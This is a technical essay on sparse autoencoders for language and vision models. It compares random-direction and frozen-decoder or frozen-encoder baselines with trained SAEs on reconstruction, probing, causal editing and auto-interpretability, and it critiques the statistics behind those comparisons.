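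In a large dictionary of random directions, the one closest to a given feature is much closer than a typical one. The cosines between random directions and the feature follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 73,728 draws from a bell curve is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean (the usual approximation, $\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ for $M$ draws, gives 4.7). The best of 73,728 random directions therefore has a cosine of 0.09 to 0.10 with the feature.

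| Direction | Signal | Interference | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the feature | 1 | 0.09 | Nearly 100% |
| Best of 73,728 random directions | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.09 | About 70% |
| Typical random direction | 0.02 | 0.09 | About 55% |

The last column shows how accurately one can guess from the activation alone whether the feature is present, when half the tokens have it. The best random direction clearly beats the 50% expected by chance, but its signal is only about as large as the interference.

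Trying more random directions barely raises the best cosine. Ten times as many would raise it from 0.09 to 0.10, and reaching 0.2 would take more than $10^{21}$ directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of 73,728 random directions reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$.

The assumption of isotropic features is less artificial than it sounds. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on how much directions must overlap when they outnumber the dimensions. For 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, the bound implies a typical cosine of at least 0.0205, while random directions have 0.0208. Placing features at random would therefore keep average interference close to the minimum.

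### Bell curves and heavy tails

The activations of a random direction also have a different distribution from those of a feature direction. On each token, a random direction's activation is the sum of small contributions from many unrelated features, and such sums tend towards a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a general version of this for high-dimensional data. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains that most one-dimensional projections look Gaussian "regardless of the structure of the data" if the data vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) uses this effect to explain why bell curves often fit data with one to three dimensions but rarely fit data with many.

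A direction aligned with a feature has an activation close to zero on most tokens and close to 1 on a few. Suppose the idealised model has 20,000 features, each active on one token in 1,000. The aligned direction's activation is then above 0.5 on one token in 1,000, while a typical random direction's is above 0.5 on about one in 25 million. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a bell curve. It would be almost exactly 3 for the random direction and about 14 for the aligned one.

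This suggests that one could find features by looking for heavy tails. Cunningham and colleagues made this argument and tested it on their SAE latents for the residual stream of Pythia-70M. Interpretability scores correlated weakly with skew (0.20), which measures a distribution's asymmetry, and with kurtosis (0.15). A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation in scores. However, SAE training favours latents that are rarely active, so most of these latents probably had heavy tails already. A sample that included random directions might show a stronger correlation. The argument also fits the good results of independent component analysis, which looks for non-Gaussian directions.

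Heavy tails do not prove that a direction is a feature. According to *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011), the typical projection is more generally a mixture of bell curves with different widths. If residual-stream vectors are much longer on some tokens than on others, even projections onto a random direction will have heavier tails than a single bell curve.

### Rebuilding activations from random vectors

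A random dictionary can reconstruct activations surprisingly well even if none of its vectors is close to a feature. One greedy method picks the dictionary vector that best matches the activation $x$, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda, 2012) analysed a procedure of this kind for compressing data, in which the list of chosen vectors serves as the compressed message.

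A vector whose cosine with the remainder is $c$ removes a share $c^2$ of its energy, or squared length. With 73,728 random vectors to choose from, the best cosine is about 0.09, so each step removes about 0.8%. After 160 steps, in the middle of the range of L0 that Korznikov and colleagues used, the share explained is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{160} \approx 0.72$$

The calculation doesn't depend on $x$ having any structure. Random Gaussian vectors have the same distribution of dot products with every vector of a given length, so the procedure would reconstruct pure noise equally well. It works because it selects the vectors that best fit $x$. A set of 160 random vectors picked without looking at $x$ would capture only 160/2,304, or 7%, of its energy. The list of the 160 best-fitting vectors out of 73,728 holds about 1,600 bits of information about $x$.

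The estimate of roughly 70% assumes ideal selection and is probably optimistic. Venkataramanan and colleagues use a fresh set of random vectors at every step, whereas an SAE has a single dictionary and soon uses up the best matches. An SAE also has to choose all its active latents at once, without checking what remains after each one. A similar calculation gives about 40% if the SAE keeps only the 160 largest dot products.

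Korznikov and colleagues measured an explained variance of 43% on Gemma-2-2B for a BatchTopK SAE with an isotropic frozen decoder and an L0 of 160. The close match with 40% is partly luck, since that SAE had a trained encoder and real activations are not noise. But it shows that reaching this level of explained variance doesn't require any information about the model's features.

Computer vision researchers had already found that a dictionary can be useful without being learned. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) built dictionaries of 1,600 vectors for small image patches and trained a linear classifier on the resulting codes to sort photographs into ten classes. With a simple threshold as the encoder, a dictionary of random noise gave 73.2% accuracy and one learned by sparse coding gave 78.5%. A dictionary of patches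 picked at random from the training images gave 78.1%, so taking the vectors from the data closed most of the gap between noise and learning.

Something similar holds for language models, but less consistently. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) built dictionaries from a model's own activations, adding an activation whenever the existing dictionary reconstructed it poorly. They then reconstructed new activations from greedily selected dictionary entries. Using these reconstructions in place of the originals worsened Pythia models' predictions about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. On Gemma 2 they did substantially more harm than SAE reconstructions, so sampled activations are not always a good substitute for a trained dictionary.

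### Unequal variance

In real models, a few directions often dominate the activations. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found this in every transformer it tested. In the final layer of XLNet, a language model with 768-dimensional vectors, one coordinate has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A random direction has an entry of about ±0.04 for that coordinate, which raises or lowers its activation by roughly 6.5. All the other coordinates together typically contribute less than 1. Most random directions in this layer therefore have activations of the same sign on nearly every token, and that single entry determines the sign.

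Such outlier coordinates can also give random directions a real pattern. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the size of a token's outlier coordinates correlates highly with the token's frequency in the training data. A random direction with a component along an outlier coordinate may therefore partly track how common a token is. A description of this pattern could be correct, but it would also fit many other random directions.

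The variation between prompts is just as uneven. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the part of the residual stream most closely tied to the model's next-token prediction has fewer than 20 effective dimensions on constrained sets of prompts. The rest of the space is far larger but varies much less per dimension.

This matters because random directions align much more closely with features by chance when there are fewer dimensions. If 20 dimensions carried all the variance, only the part of a random direction inside those dimensions would affect how its activation varies. That part would typically have a cosine of 0.22 with any given feature there, compared with 0.02 in the full space, and the highest of 73,728 such cosines would be nearly 0.8. Real activations lie between this extreme and the isotropic case. Random vectors also reconstruct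 activations better if they point where the activations vary most. When Korznikov and colleagues matched the covariance of the frozen decoder vectors to that of real activations, explained variance rose from 43% to 57%.

### Clusters and broad concepts

Activations also form clusters. K-means clustering replaces each vector with the centre of its nearest cluster, much like an SAE with only one active latent per token. In an informal experiment on two layers of Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs, though better SAE designs often exceeded 90%. In a similar test on GPT-2, clustering explained about 87% and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%.

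By the compression limit that Venkataramanan and colleagues use, 16,384 clusters could explain at most about 4% of the variance of isotropic noise in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. The figure for real activations is much higher, so they are very far from isotropic noise, but k-means alone does not show why. The figure could be high because related words cluster together or because a few outlier coordinates carry most of the variance. On a quick inspection, the Pythia clusters did seem to contain related words and contexts.

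*SplInterp* (2025) shows mathematically that SAEs generalise k-means, which makes k-means a natural comparison. In a small demonstration with 100 points in three clusters, a TopK SAE had a lower reconstruction error than k-means, but a higher error than k-means combined with a separate principal component analysis in each cluster. Good reconstruction by an SAE is therefore weak evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, since a method that assigns each token to a single cluster comes fairly close to the same error.

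Features also show signs of clustering. *Feature Geometry* compared the decoder vectors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 latents, to an equal number of random vectors. High cosine similarities were more common between SAE vectors than between random ones, especially in the middle layers. If the model's own features are arranged this way, a random direction near one of them will also be somewhat near the others in its cluster.

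Features also tend to occur together, whereas the idealised case assumes they don't. A football report has team names, scores, past-tense verbs and a certain style, and all of these may have their own features. Suppose the topic of a text determines 15 of the 20 active features. For a random direction, those 15 contributions always occur together and act like one large feature. Their sum is typically 0.08 in size, four times the contribution of a single feature. The best of 73,728 random directions for a given topic would reach 0.35, while the other five features would add interference of only 0.05, so that direction would detect the topic almost perfectly.

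This helps explain why random dictionaries do well at sparse probing, where the tasks include detecting broad concepts such as the language of a speech. Averaging over whole texts also helps, because it reduces interference from features that are active in only parts of a text. Real concepts are messier than the made-up topics, so random latents do not reach near-perfect accuracy on them.

Some of this structure may come from the text itself rather than from anything the model learned, since Heap and colleagues found similar auto-interpretability scores for SAEs on trained and random-weight transformers.

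### From top examples to a label

If features were independent, a reader would find a common theme in the top examples of a random direction only by accident. In the idealised model with 20,000 features, the direction's ten highest activations over a million tokens would come from tokens that happen to combine many features whose cosines with the direction are slightly positive. The combination would be different each time, and even the feature best aligned with the direction would be active on only 2% or 3% of such tokens.

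The result changes if features occur together. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common topics, each of which determines 15 of the 20 active features. Any random direction will by chance align best with one topic, whose 15 features together add about 0.26 to the activation. If that topic is football, the ten highest activations in a million tokens would be around 0.4, and about eight of them would come from football reports. A person or a language model asked what the examples have in common would answer "football", which is correct for those examples.

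However, "football" would be a nearly useless description of the direction. Fewer than 1% of tokens with an activation of about 0.2, half the level of the top examples, would come from football reports. The rest would come from hundreds of other topics that also happen to overlap positively with the direction. An SAE latent that really represented football would have a threshold that removed most of this weak activity, and its signal would be far above the interference.

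The numbers are invented, but the mechanism would explain why annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT as often as in those for coordinates. It would also explain why the patterns changed with the source of the text, because a different collection of texts has different topics, and a different topic will happen to fit the direction best.

The usual way of writing labels makes this worse, because the explainer is often given only the top examples. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone are often more concise and specific, and accurate about those examples, but fail to capture the rest of the distribution. Labels based on a wider sample of activations covered more of it but sometimes described the top examples less well. For a mixed direction, a wider sample would include many unrelated topics, so the label would have to be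 either vague or accurate for only a small part of the sample.

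## How well do SAEs with frozen random parts perform?

Random directions do much better when an SAE trains its other parts around them. Korznikov and colleagues (February 2026, revised November 2026) built SAEs with random decoder vectors, with random encoder vectors, and with decoder vectors that could move only a limited distance from a random start. On each of auto-interpretability, probing with one latent, and causal editing, at least one of these variants matched or nearly matched an ordinary SAE. All of them did worse at reconstruction, and the gap in probing usually widened when the probe could use five latents instead of one.

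### What training can still change

Each baseline fixes either the encoder vector $e_j$ or the decoder vector $d_j$ of every latent $j$ at a random unit vector $r_j$. The frozen-decoder baseline sets $d_j = r_j$ and trains only the encoder vectors and biases. The frozen-encoder baseline sets $e_j = r_j$ and trains only the thresholds and decoder vectors.

With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector starts at $r_j$ and may move as long as $d_j \cdot r_j \geq 0.8$. The encoder has no such limit. A decoder vector that has moved as far as this allows has the form

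$$d_j = 0.8\, r_j + 0.6\, u_j$$

where $u_j$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $r_j$. Training can choose $u_j$ freely. If $u_j$ points along one of the model's features, the decoder vector has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas the best of 73,728 untrained random directions typically reaches only 0.09 or 0.10. The choice of limit therefore makes a large difference to how random the design is:

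| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest turn | Highest possible cosine with a feature perpendicular to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 |

In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) tested soft-freezing limits of 0.80 and 0.90 in a smaller experiment on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. Noël trained six SAEs per model from the same random start: one with an unrestricted decoder, two with soft-frozen decoders, and one each with a lower learning rate, fewer active latents and a different order of training text. Noël then switched off single latents and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When all six SAEs were measured at the same tokens, differences between them in which latents mattered most accounted for 0.0% of the variance for Gemma-2-2B and 2.4% for Gemma-3-1B, so neither limit seems to have reordered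 the latents much. However, the SAEs saw only 12 million tokens, and the comparison covers only latents that fired at a common position in all six.

The random vectors are either isotropic or matched to the covariance of real activations. Covariance matching uses some information about the model, because it captures which directions vary most and which coordinates vary together, but it uses none about individual features. Korznikov and colleagues tried both kinds of vectors for the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, but only isotropic vectors for the soft-frozen decoder.

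### The training runs

The main experiments use the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Korznikov and colleagues repeated them on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. The Llama SAEs have 131,072 latents, or 32 per dimension, the same ratio as the Gemma SAEs.

The authors trained each SAE on 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, which took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. They trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU versions at L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. The ordinary SAEs and the baselines had the same initial values, order of training data and hyperparameters, so differences in their scores should come from the frozen parts and any difference in how the random vectors were drawn.

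### Results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, with standard deviations across runs. Causal editing is the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
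| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 ± 0.000 | 0.669 ± 0.010 | 0.768 ± 0.013 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 ± 0.004 | 0.609 ± 0.010 | 0.682 ± 0.008 | 0.400 ± 0.039 |

Korznikov and colleagues give headline figures for their baselines of 0.87 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The probing figure matches the frozen decoder in the table, and the editing figure matches the soft-frozen one. Neither variant does that well on both tests, since the frozen decoder scored 0.55 on editing and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing. In their revised paper, Korznikov and colleagues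 recommend reading the gap on each metric separately instead of looking for a single pass or fail.

**Reconstruction.** The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE but left 45% more variance unexplained (0.215 compared with 0.148). The better frozen decoder left almost three times as much unexplained as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also fed the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how much its predictions changed. By this measure, the soft-frozen SAEs were about as good as fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type, and sometimes better. The other two baselines were modestly worse than fully trained SAEs.

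The JumpReLU results are similar, with explained variance of 0.852 for the trained SAE and 0.789 for the soft-frozen one. The main difference is that the isotropic frozen encoder explained 0.609 of the variance with JumpReLU but only 0.475 with BatchTopK, probably because JumpReLU training sets a separate threshold for each latent. When the encoder vectors are frozen, the thresholds are the only way to control when a latent fires, so setting them separately should matter more than usual.

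Covariance matching improved reconstruction with a frozen decoder but made it much worse with a frozen encoder. The covariance-matched JumpReLU version had an explained variance of −0.017, slightly worse than always outputting the average activation. When encoder vectors lean towards the same high-variance directions, their latents tend to fire on the same tokens, which may leave few latents to distinguish the other tokens. But on layer 19, the two ways of drawing encoder vectors gave similar explained variance, so the poor result must also depend on something particular to layer 12.

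**Probing.** With one latent, the covariance-matched frozen decoder scored 0.029 below the trained SAE, about one standard deviation. The JumpReLU frozen decoder with isotropic vectors scored almost the same as the trained SAE (0.702 compared with 0.704). The soft-frozen decoder did worse than the fully frozen one despite having more freedom. Its score of 0.659 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained on this model by probing the raw coordinates of the residual stream without an SAE.

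The trained SAE gained 0.128 when the probe could use five latents, while the soft-frozen decoder gained only 0.064. This left the soft-frozen decoder 0.126 behind, about four standard deviations. Chanin's SAE with entirely random weights scored 0.744 with five latents, although on a reduced set of datasets. The soft-frozen SAE therefore has no clear lead over a random one on this test. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that frozen SAEs are worse at combining complementary information from several latents.

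**Causal editing.** The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at an L0 of 160 and reached 0.78 at 320, while the trained SAE stayed between about 0.72 and 0.74. The fully frozen decoder was much weaker, scoring 0.55 or 0.56 at the lower L0 values and 0.57 to 0.62 at the higher ones. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, so at the lower L0 values the fully frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement.

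The SAE with a frozen encoder did better on editing than the one with a frozen decoder, but worse on probing. One would expect this, since probing depends only on the encoder and editing also depends on the decoder.

### Interpretability scores and example latents

For the auto-interpretability test, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each variant at an L0 of 160, excluding those that fired on fewer than one token in a million. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of its top-activating sequences. A second copy of the model then judged the balanced set of 100 test sequences, on which guessing would score 0.50.

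The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. If scores typically vary by about 0.1 from latent to latent, the standard error of this gap is 0.01, so the gap could reflect a small real difference or chance.

The paper describes the scores of its frozen variants as high in general, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. These latents still seem to have clearer patterns than the untrained ones that Paulo and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 9B, which had a median score of 0.54 on a similar balanced test. The two experiments used different models and test sequences, and the frozen encoder had trained thresholds, so the difference is hard to attribute to one cause.

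The authors also read the sequences that activated some of the best-scoring latents in each sample. The paper shows two latents from the soft-frozen decoder and one from the frozen encoder. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of latents in the frozen variants include:

- time-related expressions that indicate future events and deadlines
- words for kindness and other positive traits of people
- names of sports teams

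These are broader than single words. A latent for future events, for instance, has to fire on many different phrases, and its description has to predict which new sequences contain one. The examples show that frozen SAEs can have latents with a clear pattern, but not how common such latents are, because the authors picked the examples for their high scores.

### A later layer and a larger model

The next table gives the BatchTopK results for the other two settings, again at an L0 of 160. It includes the covariance-matched frozen decoder and the isotropic frozen encoder.

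| SAE | Gemma layer 19: explained variance | Gemma layer 19: five-latent probing | Gemma layer 19: causal editing | Llama layer 16: explained variance | Llama layer 16: five-latent probing | Llama layer 16: causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.512 | 0.805 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.509 | 0.699 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.818 | 0.493 | 0.426 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
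| Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.812 | 0.492 | 0.424 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

Freezing the decoder hurt reconstruction most on Llama, where the soft-frozen decoder fell 0.106 short of the trained SAE, compared with 0.067 on layer 12 of Gemma. The isotropic frozen decoder explained 27% of the variance, down from 43%. This fits the geometry of random vectors, since 160 active ones cover a smaller share of Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream than of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional one.

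The soft-frozen decoder did better in probing on Gemma layer 19 and Llama than on layer 12. With one latent, it beat the covariance-matched frozen decoder in both settings, whereas on layer 12 it did worse. With five latents, its gap to the trained SAE was 0.077 on Gemma layer 19 and 0.026 on Llama. Its poor probing result on layer 12 is therefore not a general property of the design.

The revised paper adds Welch tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than their variation across runs would explain. On Llama, every frozen variant had significantly lower explained variance than the trained SAE, while the soft-frozen decoder did not differ significantly from it in probing or causal editing. But the standard deviations for single-latent probing were about 0.04, so the tests could easily miss a difference of a few points.

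Frozen and fully trained SAEs scored nearly the same on causal editing in both settings, but the test barely separated any of the SAEs. On Llama, a JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, so it had apparently failed to train and was reproducing only the average activation. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained JumpReLU SAE. All the other Llama SAEs had to score within or near this narrow range unless they made the model worse. The close scores on Llama are therefore weak evidence that frozen SAEs are as useful for editing as trained ones, and the same is probably true of Gemma layer 19, where the trained SAE scored only 0.512.

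### TopK SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the simpler TopK design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, because TopK was much better than the other designs at recovering known features from their synthetic data. If that advantage carried over to real activations, a fully trained TopK SAE should have outperformed its frozen versions by a wider margin. Instead, the results were similar to BatchTopK's. The frozen variants were competitive, and the soft-frozen decoder did well on every metric.

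### Vision models

The paper's comparison on images is less clear-cut. It uses public SAEs for four layers (3, 5, 7 and 9) of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. It compares each SAE with a random one that has the same architecture and standard random starting weights. The random SAEs are entirely untrained, so they are closer to the raw random directions of the earlier experiments than to the frozen baselines.

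The comparison of trained and random latents used latents that were active less than 0.1% of the time. It looked at images from the top of each latent's activation range and from its 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles, which is a better check than Szegedy and colleagues' method of looking only at the top images. The difference between trained and random latents was not always sharp, and looking at images without a score cannot show how large it was.

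Choosing rare latents may also have favoured the random SAEs. A random direction is usually active on about half of inputs. One that is active on fewer than 0.1% probably points away from the average activation, so only unusual inputs activate it, and those inputs may resemble one another.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) gives figures for SAEs with frozen decoders in two other vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These SAEs use ReLU and a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents. The figures below are averages over several training runs.

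| Model and layer | Decoder | Unexplained variance | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | Trained | 0.105 | 552 |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | Frozen at random | 0.185 | 1,177 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | Trained | 0.096 | 223 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | Frozen at random | 0.140 | 929 |

The frozen SAEs explained more than 80% of the variance, far more than those of Korznikov and colleagues. But they needed more than 768 active latents, the number of entries in the model's vectors, so they hardly count as sparse. Freezing the decoder worsened reconstruction in both experiments, and it also reduced sparsity in the one that used a penalty instead of a fixed quota of active latents.

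Li also tested whether removing a latent from the model's activations has the same effect as removing its closest counterpart in another SAE. A pair passed if the two effects on the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Between independently trained SAEs, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, but none passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder.

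The failure of the frozen SAEs follows almost directly from the geometry. Among 6,144 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.13. Removing such a latent would leave at least 98% of the squared effect unmatched at the layer where the edit takes place, while the test allows 25%. The result shows that a frozen decoder does not contain close copies of trained features, but it provides little evidence about whether people could interpret the latents it does have.

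## Do the frozen-SAE results show that random directions are as good?

The frozen-SAE results are only indirect evidence about random directions. Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can do well on several standard tests when its encoder or decoder is random and the other is trained to fit it. This is a serious problem for the tests. But in the variants that came closest to ordinary SAEs, training still determined when each latent fires, and in the best of them it also determined part of what each latent writes.

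### Learned firing patterns

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend only on the encoder, which is still trained when the decoder is frozen. The headline probing score of 0.69 comes from learned reading directions paired with random writing directions, so it is weak evidence about random reading directions. Korznikov and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, although they describe the frozen encoder as the baseline with predetermined firing patterns.

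A latent is not defined by the direction it writes alone. Li shuffled the encoder vectors among the latents of a vision model's SAE and left the decoder vectors in place. This paired each original latent with a second latent that wrote the same direction but fired on different parts of the images. Li removed each latent in a pair separately and compared the changes in the model's output, which were similar in none of 640 pairs.

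The frozen encoder is the closer test of random directions, and it did worse than a trained SAE on single-latent probing in all six combinations of SAE type and model layer. With isotropic vectors, the gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.638, no better than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from the raw coordinates of the residual stream. Only about 30% of its latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7.

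However, training adjusts the encoder to make the best use of a fixed set of random vectors, and the firing patterns that achieve this need not match any concept. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, the frozen-decoder SAE did about as well on probing as the frozen-encoder SAE, so its trained encoder had apparently learned little that a probe could use. This supports the authors' suspicion that a probe can reach a respectable score without any learned features.

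An experiment with less training around the random part supports the same conclusion as the frozen encoder. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) fitted a sparse classifier to predict clinical trial outcomes from a Llama model's activations. Replacing the SAE's latents with a random dictionary roughly halved the share of the classifier's features that a language model could name accurately.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

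The soft-frozen decoder matched ordinary SAEs on causal editing, so the interpretation of the results depends heavily on how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can hardly have learned any features. Each decoder vector must keep a cosine of at least $\tau = 0.8$ with its random start, which confines it to a cap on the unit sphere. The chance that a given feature direction $f$ lies in any of the $m$ caps is at most

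$$P(f \text{ in any cap}) \leq m\, e^{-n\tau^2/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, this is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the SAE must owe its scores to "vanishingly small adjustments" that let it combine nearly random vectors efficiently.

The bound is sound. Because the starting vectors are uniform on the sphere, it holds for any fixed feature, however the model arranges the others. It can also be extended to the paper's experiments on artificial data, where a feature counts as recovered if some decoder vector has a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. To get that close, a soft-frozen vector would need an initial cosine of at least $2 \times 0.8^2 - 1 = 0.28$ with the feature. By the same formula, the chance that any vector in the dictionary starts that close is below $10^{-34}$. Almost certainly, then, no single soft-frozen latent will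 recover a given feature by the paper's own standard.

The conclusion about tiny adjustments does not follow, because a vector can be far from an exact match and still much closer to a feature than chance allows. If a decoder vector starts with a cosine of $c$ to a feature, training can raise it to

$$0.8\,c + 0.6\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

For the best of 73,728 random starts, the cosine therefore rises from 0.09 or 0.10 to about 0.67. In the idealised model with 20 active features per token, a direction with a cosine of 0.67 would detect its feature almost perfectly, while the best untrained direction would be right about 70% of the time. Even a limit of 0.95 allows a learned component of length 0.31, about three times the best alignment expected by chance.

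Several latents could also share a feature. Suppose $k$ soft-frozen latents fire together with equal strength, and training has turned each of them as far as possible towards the same feature. The learned parts of their decoder vectors add up, while the random parts mostly cancel. The cosine between their sum and the feature is

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/k}}$$

which is 0.83 for four latents. The spherical-cap argument covers single latents, so it does not exclude this.

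These calculations show what the constraint permits, and the scores suggest that training uses that freedom. On layer 12 of Gemma, the BatchTopK SAEs with isotropic frozen and soft-frozen decoders differ only in whether the decoder vectors can turn. Letting them turn raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785, closing 84% of the gap to the fully trained SAE. It also raised the causal-editing score from 0.562 to 0.728. Improvements this large are hard to attribute to tiny changes in the decoder vectors.

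The turn did not improve probing, and the five-latent score fell. Training therefore seems to have improved what the latents output, but not how well their firing patterns track the tested concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because, when they trained an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, the cosines between its decoder vectors and their starting points were still concentrated near 0.8 after 10% of training. The soft-frozen design therefore resembles an ordinary SAE early in training fairly well. But that SAE had already learned a great deal by then, with explained variance at 0.82, so the resemblance doesn't show that the soft-frozen dictionary is random.

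### Choosing the best baseline

For each test, the headline figures report the best baseline, using whichever method of drawing the random vectors worked better. This is reasonable for checking whether some partly random SAE can pass a given test, but it overstates how well any one of them does overall.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores also biases the result upward. Suppose five baselines had the same true probing score, and each measured average had a standard error of 0.015. The highest of the five would then exceed the true score by about 0.017 on average. That is more than half the measured gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the best baseline on layer 12.

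### Three seeds per design

The revised paper compares each frozen variant with the trained SAE of the same type. Five frozen variants, two SAE types and three model layers give 30 comparisons per metric. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on causal editing. If frozen and trained SAEs were equally good, only one or two of the 30 would be expected to be significant. The published means and standard deviations yield the same counts for probing and causal editing if the tests are one-sided and the probing tests use a single latent.

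Six of the ten non-significant results on causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder. The other four come from the variants with a fully frozen part, which were significantly worse than trained SAEs in 20 of 24 comparisons. On this metric, the claim that baselines match trained SAEs holds only for the soft-frozen design, in which training can adjust both the encoder and the decoder.

Each average comes from only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. On causal editing at layer 12, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.008 higher than the trained BatchTopK SAE. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 in favour of the trained SAE to 0.11 in favour of the soft-frozen decoder. On single-latent probing with Llama, the trained SAE scored 0.014 higher, which is compatible with a true difference anywhere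 from 0.08 against it to 0.11 in its favour.

To show equality, one would have to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then narrow the interval until it fits within that range. With standard deviations of about 0.04, an interval of 0.03 on either side would take roughly 15 runs of each design. At 12 GPU hours per run, this is feasible for one layer and one SAE type.

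### The collapsed SAE on Llama

More seeds would not help if a test cannot distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. The Llama SAE that output only the average activation scored 0.485 on causal editing, just 0.042 below the trained SAE, although the gap was statistically significant.

The Llama score is odd even for a failed SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma, a JumpReLU SAE with equally poor reconstruction scored 0.423, well below the roughly 0.5 expected from an edit that changes nothing. Overwriting an entity's vector with something close to an average evidently damaged facts that the edit should have preserved. On Llama, overwriting the vector seems to have done little damage, possibly because the model has already copied the relevant facts to later tokens by layer 16. Editing the entity's vector would then come too late to have much effect with any SAE.

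RAVEL may also be poorly suited to Llama. Chanin ran it only on Gemma because SAEBench's entity lists and prompt templates for the test are specific to Gemma-2-2B. This cannot fully explain why the Llama scores are close together, since scores on layer 19 of Gemma also range only from 0.491 to 0.512.

### An audit of the benchmarks

In an audit of SAEBench published in May 2026, Chanin examined how much a score changes when the test is repeated on the same SAE with another random seed. Chanin also checked whether the score improves during training and separates different SAEs, and whether it rises with true quality on artificial data, where the correct features are known.

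For the first question, Chanin ran each test five times on a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The standard deviation $s$ of the five scores gives the smallest difference that a comparison of two single runs can reliably detect at the 95% level:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $t$ value, 2.78, accounts for estimating $s$ from only five runs. The next table compares these thresholds with the gaps for BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer. A negative lead means the baseline scored higher.

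| Test | Baseline | Trained SAE's lead | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | Headline baseline | 0.03 | 0.016 |
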